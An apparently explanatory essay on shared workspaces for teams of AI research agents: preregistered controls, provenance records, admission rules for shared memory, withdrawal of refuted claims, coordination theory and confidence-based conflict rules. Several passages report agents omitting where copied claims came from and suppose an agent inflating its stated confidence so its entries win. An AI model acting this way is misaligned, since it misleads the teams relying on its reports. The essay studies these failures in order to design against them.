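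Before the measurements, the principal investigator wrote down what would count as success. The contrast had to fall within 20% of the prediction, and each target's error had to stay below 30% of the predicted contrast, which made ten accuracy criteria. The plan also included control measurements that should come out the same whether or not the law was true. If any control failed, the result would be inconclusive.

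The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls. In one of them, shifting every pulse by the same phase should have left the signal unchanged, but the signal changed. The experimentalist agent found that the signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning and had also jumped by 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The equipment had been alternating every ten minutes between two programs with different phase shifts, so the two programs had sampled the drifting signal at different times. The principal investigator classified the run as inconclusive.

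The agents kept the criteria and changed the procedure. Switching programs every 30 seconds didn't solve the problem in a short trial, but alternating the phases within one program did. They then ran the experiment for six hours in randomised order and fixed the predictions before analysing the targets. All the controls passed. The law predicted a contrast of 39.7 ± 1.3 thousandths of a weighted photon count, and the measured value was 40.0 ± 0.4.

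Repeating an experiment until it succeeds usually exaggerates the result. That is less of a concern here because the agents repeated it when the controls failed, not because they disliked the results on the targets. A rule written in advance required the inconclusive verdict, so the agents needed no special insight to reach it. If they had chosen their criteria afterwards, ten successes out of ten might have looked convincing.

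The final run supports the claim that ten calibration settings are enough to predict these four targets, within fairly wide margins. The claim that fewer would not be enough rests only on the mathematics. The experiment took place in one laboratory, and the raw photon counts stayed on the instrument's computer. The principal investigator agent judged the measurements from the experimentalist agent's reports, so it could have missed an error in how the experimentalist processed the data.

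Other agents may not notice a drifting signal. *Agentic Calibration of Superconducting Qubits* (Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tunes parts of a quantum computer. According to The Quantum Insider's *OpenAI Says AI Agents May Make Great Quantum Lab Assistants*, the agent needed little help when the signals were clear but did worse when they were ambiguous. Controls with limits set in advance are most useful when signals are ambiguous, because the agent doesn't have to recognise the problem by eye.

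### Where no cheap check exists

Many claims can't be settled by a proof checker or a six-hour experiment. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, point out that physicists' models usually involve approximations, and that deciding whether these are good enough takes measurements and judgement. A claim that a diet prevents heart disease might take decades to test, and nobody can rerun history to test an explanation of a war.

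Ding and colleagues rank the signals that can support a claim. Formal proof comes first, followed by software tests and physical experiments, with human judgement and a model's own opinion near the bottom. Nine systems in their survey, which centres on computing research, ran the whole research cycle by themselves. Only one of the nine included outside validation in the cycle, and that system predates language-model agents.

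When reviewers can't test a whole claim, they can still test parts of it. Reed and colleagues recommend checking units, rough sizes and extreme cases in which the right answer is obvious. For example, a reviewer can tell without a laboratory that a formula for signal strength is wrong if it gives a strong signal when there is no sample.

In an observational study, a reviewer can look for an effect where none should exist. Suppose an agent's analysis links adults' vitamin D levels to depression. The reviewer could apply the same analysis to whether those people broke a bone as children, long before the blood test. If it finds a link there too, the analysis is probably picking up some other difference between people with high and low vitamin D, such as income. The reviewer can also have an agent run every defensible version of the analysis. Four yes-or-no choices, such as whether to exclude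 people who take supplements, give 16 versions. A link that appears in 15 of them deserves more trust than one that appears in two, although a fault in the data could affect all 16.

When an outcome is years away, an agent can at least commit to a prediction now. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a system for robot navigation that stores each prediction with its eventual outcome on a card that nobody can alter, so the agent can't later rewrite a failed hypothesis. The same method would work for a forecast about a diet or a policy, though readers would have to wait for the outcome.

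Most of these tests need the data, the code and a list of what the agents tried. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) argues that in fields without proofs, a record of the work has to serve the role that proof serves in mathematics. A reviewer can use the record to check whether the agent tried one analysis or all 16 before it reported a link. But the record can't fully replace proof, because an agent can keep a complete record of work that reaches a false conclusion.

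## How can a workspace record where claims came from and withdraw the false ones?

An agent that finds five posts approving method X can't tell from the posts alone whether they rest on five experiments or one. If someone later refutes the claim that X works, the team also has to find everything other agents built on it. Both tasks require a record of each claim's provenance, meaning the source, run or earlier claim it rests on.

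### What to record

Many stores keep at least an author and a time. *AISAC* (2025), a scientific assistant, attaches both to everything its agents write on a shared blackboard. It also keeps a log of their actions that agents can add to but not change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, go further and link each record to the ones it derives from. A full record of A's claim might look like this:

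| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Claim 1 |
| Author | Agent A, with its model and version |
| Exact statement | 148 of 200 science questions right with method X and 142 without it, one run each |
| Evidence | Runs 14 and 15, the script, question set 3, training file batch 7 |
| Parent claims | None |
| Checks | C read the post but ran nothing |
| Status | Provisional |
| Objections | None so far |

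The exact statement makes exaggeration easier to spot, because anyone who reads that method X "improves reasoning" can follow the link and compare the two. Readers can also compare the word "verified" with the entry under checks.

### Counting sources instead of approvals

Suppose five agents approve claim 1. B finds it plausible, C checks A's arithmetic, and E opens the result file and sees 148. F cites C's approval, and G cites F's. Software can trace each approval back to a record that depends on no other, such as a run or an outside document. All five lead to A's two runs, so the store should show five approvals resting on one source. C's check makes an arithmetic error less likely, but none of the approvals makes it less likely that A's result was due to chance.

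Now suppose H retrains both versions with new seeds and tests them on the same 200 questions. The two experiments share their questions, so the store should count runs and question sets separately, which here gives two pairs of runs and one question set.

### Testing rules for admission

A store could also refuse any claim that lacks two independent sources. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this rule with several others in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. In each test, six agents work on an invented scenario for six rounds. The agents propose claims, a rule determines which ones enter the store, and a separate agent, the consumer, answers a question using only the store. In one scenario, one agent's document names Petra Kyle as the new head of a county board, while another agent's document names Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent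 receives a register entry that confirms Kyle.

They ran 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The ranges below run from the lowest model to the highest:

| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Consumer gave the false answer | Consumer gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
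| Majority of cited sources | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| A language model decides | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Authoritative type of source | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Requiring two sources kept out most false claims, but with every model it kept out an even larger share of the true ones. True claims in these scenarios rarely came with two separate sources, so the consumer often had nothing to answer from. A store could instead admit a claim with one source and label it that way. Li and colleagues didn't test such labels, since each of their rules either admitted a claim or kept it out.

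The best rule admitted a claim if it was recent, it came from an authoritative type of source, such as an official register, and nothing contradicted it. The rule relied entirely on the source label. The consumer repeated a false claim 70% of the time when a reworded copy was labeled as a register document, and never when such a copy was labeled "web text".

Rewording also defeated the two-source rule, which recognises copies by their similar wording. The rule blocked every word-for-word copy but admitted 72% of the reworded false claims. Li and colleagues then gave the rule a record of which source had copied which, information a real store wouldn't have. With that record, the rule rejected every copy, but when claims had a second, independent source, it admitted 95% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones. So even perfect provenance can't show that two independent sources are right,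 though it can stop one source from counting twice.

Two published tools did little to keep errors out. Mem0 merges duplicate entries, which removed repetition but left about as many false answers. A-MemGuard checks for inconsistencies, but it rejected at most 18% of false claims because most false claims agreed with the documents they cited. All the scenarios are fictional, so the benchmark is useful for comparing rules but not for estimating how often such errors occur in real work.

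### Writing in stages

MemTX separates writing a claim down from letting other agents act on it. A new record is tentative, and other agents normally can't see it. Before committing it, the software checks four things in order:

1. The writer is confident enough, or the source has enough authority.
2. The claim is still within the period for which it holds.
3. It doesn't conflict with an existing record.
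4. Nothing it derives from is awaiting withdrawal.

An agent also can't take an irreversible action, such as paying a refund, while a tentative record is waiting.

MemTX succeeded in 76% to 96% of 90 test cases, depending on the model, and beat all eight alternatives with four of the five models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it scored 76% and the best alternative scored 78%, which is effectively a tie. Li and colleagues wrote the cases around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent, so its advantage may be smaller in ordinary work.

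A separate scheme with almost the same name, *MemTxn* (2026), rejects unsupported edits and restores the complete earlier state after a fault. This works well if someone notices the fault at once, but if a team refutes a claim after a week, restoring the old state would also remove the sound work done since then.

### Withdrawing a claim

Withdrawing the false claim and following its links to the claims that depend on it is usually better. Suppose claim 1 supports claims 2 and 3, and claim 2 supports claim 4. D then discovers that batch 7 contains test questions, and a clean experiment shows no gain from method X.

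| Claim | Rests on | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Method X adds 3 points | A's two runs | Withdrawn |
| 2. Method Y adds another 2 points | Claim 1's 74% for X alone, and B's 76% for both | Reopened, because B needs a clean comparison |
| 3. Method X is worth its extra training time | Claim 1 | Reopened, with no support left |
| 4. The final model should use method Y | Claim 2 | Reopened, pending the result for claim 2 |

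Claims 2, 3 and 4 lose their accepted status, but the refutation doesn't prove any of them false. Method Y may well help, for example. The team should recheck claim 2 before claim 4, because if claim 2 holds up, they can accept claim 4 again without further work.

Claim 4 might also have a second parent, such as a clean test of method Y alone. If either parent was enough by itself, claim 4 could stay accepted. If it depended on both, it would have to be reopened. The record should therefore state whether a claim depends on all its parents or needs only one. Claim 1 should stay visible, marked as withdrawn and linked to D's evidence, so that nobody repeats the same experiment on the same data.

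MemTX is stricter and permanently revokes every claim that derives from a withdrawn one. It also sets summaries and shared copies aside until someone rebuilds them from sources that are still valid. If an agent has already acted on the claim, the software logs a reversal where one is possible and otherwise records the damage. Revoking every derived claim makes sense for refunds, but in research it would revoke claim 4 even if a clean test supported it, and its author would have to post it again.

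Li and colleagues used a program to examine 5.5 million possible states of MemTX. After they fixed one fault that their checks had exposed, the program found no state in which a withdrawal missed a linked record.

### Copies outside the store

A withdrawal can reach only the claims that someone linked to the original. Suppose E has copied "method X adds 3 points" into its private notes without the identifier. When the team withdraws claim 1, the notes don't change. A week later, E posts the sentence as its own finding, with no parent. The store now shows a new claim from what looks like a new source, and this claim appears to confirm the refuted result.

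Agents do leave out such links. In one group of MemTX tests, agents copied private material into a shared summary and then acted on the summary. All nine methods failed every case, and GPT-5.5 didn't declare where the material came from. In the admission benchmark, Qwen agents proposed 78 claims and never declared that any of them relied on a shared claim, although some may not have relied on one.

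In the same benchmark, when Li and colleagues stopped the Claude agents from reading the store, the agents proposed 2.2 claims per configuration instead of 8.3. The number of false claims that entered the store barely changed, from 28 to 27. Almost all the false claims came from the documents the agents received.

The store can fill some of these gaps by logging who reads what. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) recommends this as a low-overhead way to monitor agents. In its main study, joint success never occurred in the 1,214 runs where no agent read another's entry. Reading a claim doesn't prove that an agent used it, so the log shows only which claims an agent might have relied on. But when the team withdraws claim 1, software can use the log to notify every agent that has read it.

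It is safer to keep the identifier in private notes and look up the current entry before each use. An agent that already has the claim in its context may need to restart from corrected notes. Few systems can do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing or repairing it, and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

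### When agents have to wait for one another

Even a well-recorded withdrawal takes time to reach everyone. E might start an expensive training run based on claim 1 just after D withdraws it. The team could make every agent wait until all the others have confirmed what they know, but this coordination is slow. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains when a system can do without it.

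In a group of computers, two jobs are deadlocked when each is waiting for the other. A computer that has seen both waits can announce the deadlock immediately, because no later message can undo it. But a computer that knows of no references to a piece of data has to hear from all the others before deleting it, because one of them may still have a reference.

Detecting deadlock is monotonic, meaning that more input never removes anything from the output. If P is the program and the inputs S are a subset of the inputs T, then

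$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; P(S) \subseteq P(T)$$

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program can be implemented consistently without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Consistent here means the result doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. Ameloot and colleagues proved the theorem for one formal model of networked databases. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends it to a much wider class of systems, including those with several acceptable outputs for one input.

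"At least two agents have posted a test of method X" is a monotonic statement because once it is true, later posts can't make it false. "Nobody has refuted method X" is non-monotonic because the next post may be a refutation. A workspace that withdraws claims depends on non-monotonic statements, so it needs some coordination.

A workspace can limit waiting to a few occasions by using a method some online shops use for their carts. When a customer removes an item, the software keeps it on the original list and also adds it to a second list, of removals. Both lists only grow, so every copy of the cart ends up the same whatever order the changes arrive in. If a workspace handles claims and withdrawals this way, agents can post either without waiting.

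At checkout, however, the shop could miss a removal that arrives late. The equivalent in a workspace is any step that depends on no one having an objection, such as publishing a report or starting a costly run. Before that step, the agents should confirm that they have posted everything they know. In Hellerstein's terms, closing the list is a commitment, like closing the polls in an election. If someone finds a leak the next day, the team has to issue a correction.

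The theorem applies more easily to the store than to the agents. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) uses it to explain why a shared notebook helped a team of planning agents without any locks. The agents only added notes, so they had no edits to reconcile. But an agent's next note can depend on which notes it has already read, so the order of the notes may still matter.

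In the admission benchmark, Li and colleagues changed the order of arrival in ten scenarios while the store admitted everything. The number of true or false claims written changed in all ten scenarios with Llama and in six with Gemma, but in none with Qwen. The models ran without random sampling, so chance word choices can't explain the changes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that messages can also drift in meaning as agents pass them on.

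Consistency also doesn't make a claim true, because every copy of the store can contain the same false statement that method X adds 3 points.

### When the more confident entry wins

A store also needs a rule for two entries that contradict each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a short program for a blackboard in which each entry has a value, an author, a time and a stated confidence. The program rejects a new entry if the existing one has higher confidence. Otherwise the new entry overwrites the old one, even if the two confidences are equal. Roitman gives no test results for the rule.

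Suppose A writes that method X helps, with a confidence of 0.95. D has found the leak but is careful, and writes that the gain is unproven, with a confidence of 0.8. The program rejects D's entry because its confidence is lower. If an agent states no confidence, the program assigns the default of 1.0, so that agent's entry would replace A's, and only another entry at 1.0 could then replace it.

The rule would work if stated confidence matched accuracy. Suppose instead that a careful agent is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence, while an overconfident one is right 60% of the time and states 95%. They answer yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Only the careful agent is right on 32% of all questions, and only the overconfident one is right on 12%, so they disagree on 44%. The rule always picks the overconfident agent's answer, so it settles only 27% of the disagreements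 correctly (0.12/0.44), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Larger teams make this worse. If each of 20 agents independently has a 10% chance of posting a wrong value at full confidence, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. An agent whose goal is to make its entries last would also have a reason to state a confidence of 1.0 every time.

One alternative is to adjust each agent's stated confidence using its record. If an agent has been right on 60% of the claims it rated at 0.95, the store can treat its next 0.95 as 0.6. Roitman mentions a similar idea for voting, in which agents with better records get more weight. Adjusting confidence this way requires many claims that the team has already settled by other means.

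MemTX mostly decides conflicts by the authority of the source, and sends ties between different sources to a person. It admits a record only if its stated confidence meets a minimum, but in scripted tests, lowering that minimum until every record passed changed none of the safety results. MemTX also rejects any write based on an outdated view of the store, whatever the source's authority. However, the agent can try again, and the second attempt no longer counts as outdated.

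*Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes a ranking that ignores confidence. It ranks a team's entries above an individual's, breaks ties by ranking valid entries above outdated ones, and breaks any remaining ties in favor of the more recently maintained entry. This would protect the team from one overconfident agent, but it would also rank D's private note about batch 7 below the team's claim about method X.

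For research claims, it is probably safest to keep both entries, mark the claim as disputed and weigh the evidence by type of check. A fresh experiment should count for more than a rerun, and a rerun for more than a reading, however confident the agents say they are. The admission benchmark gives some support for keeping both entries. When the store contained a false claim and no true rival, the consumer repeated the false claim in 98% of cases, partly because it was instructed to use only what was in the store. When the store also contained a true claim, the consumer gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%. In all the cases with a rival, an authoritative source later confirmed the truth, so keeping both entries might offer less protection when the claims are equally matched.

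When claims conflict, the software should mark the dispute rather than rely on the reading agent to notice it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the position of conflicting texts in a model's context affected which one the model followed. It also describes a failure in which the model's answer hides the conflict. Marking the dispute also lets the team see which claim to test next.
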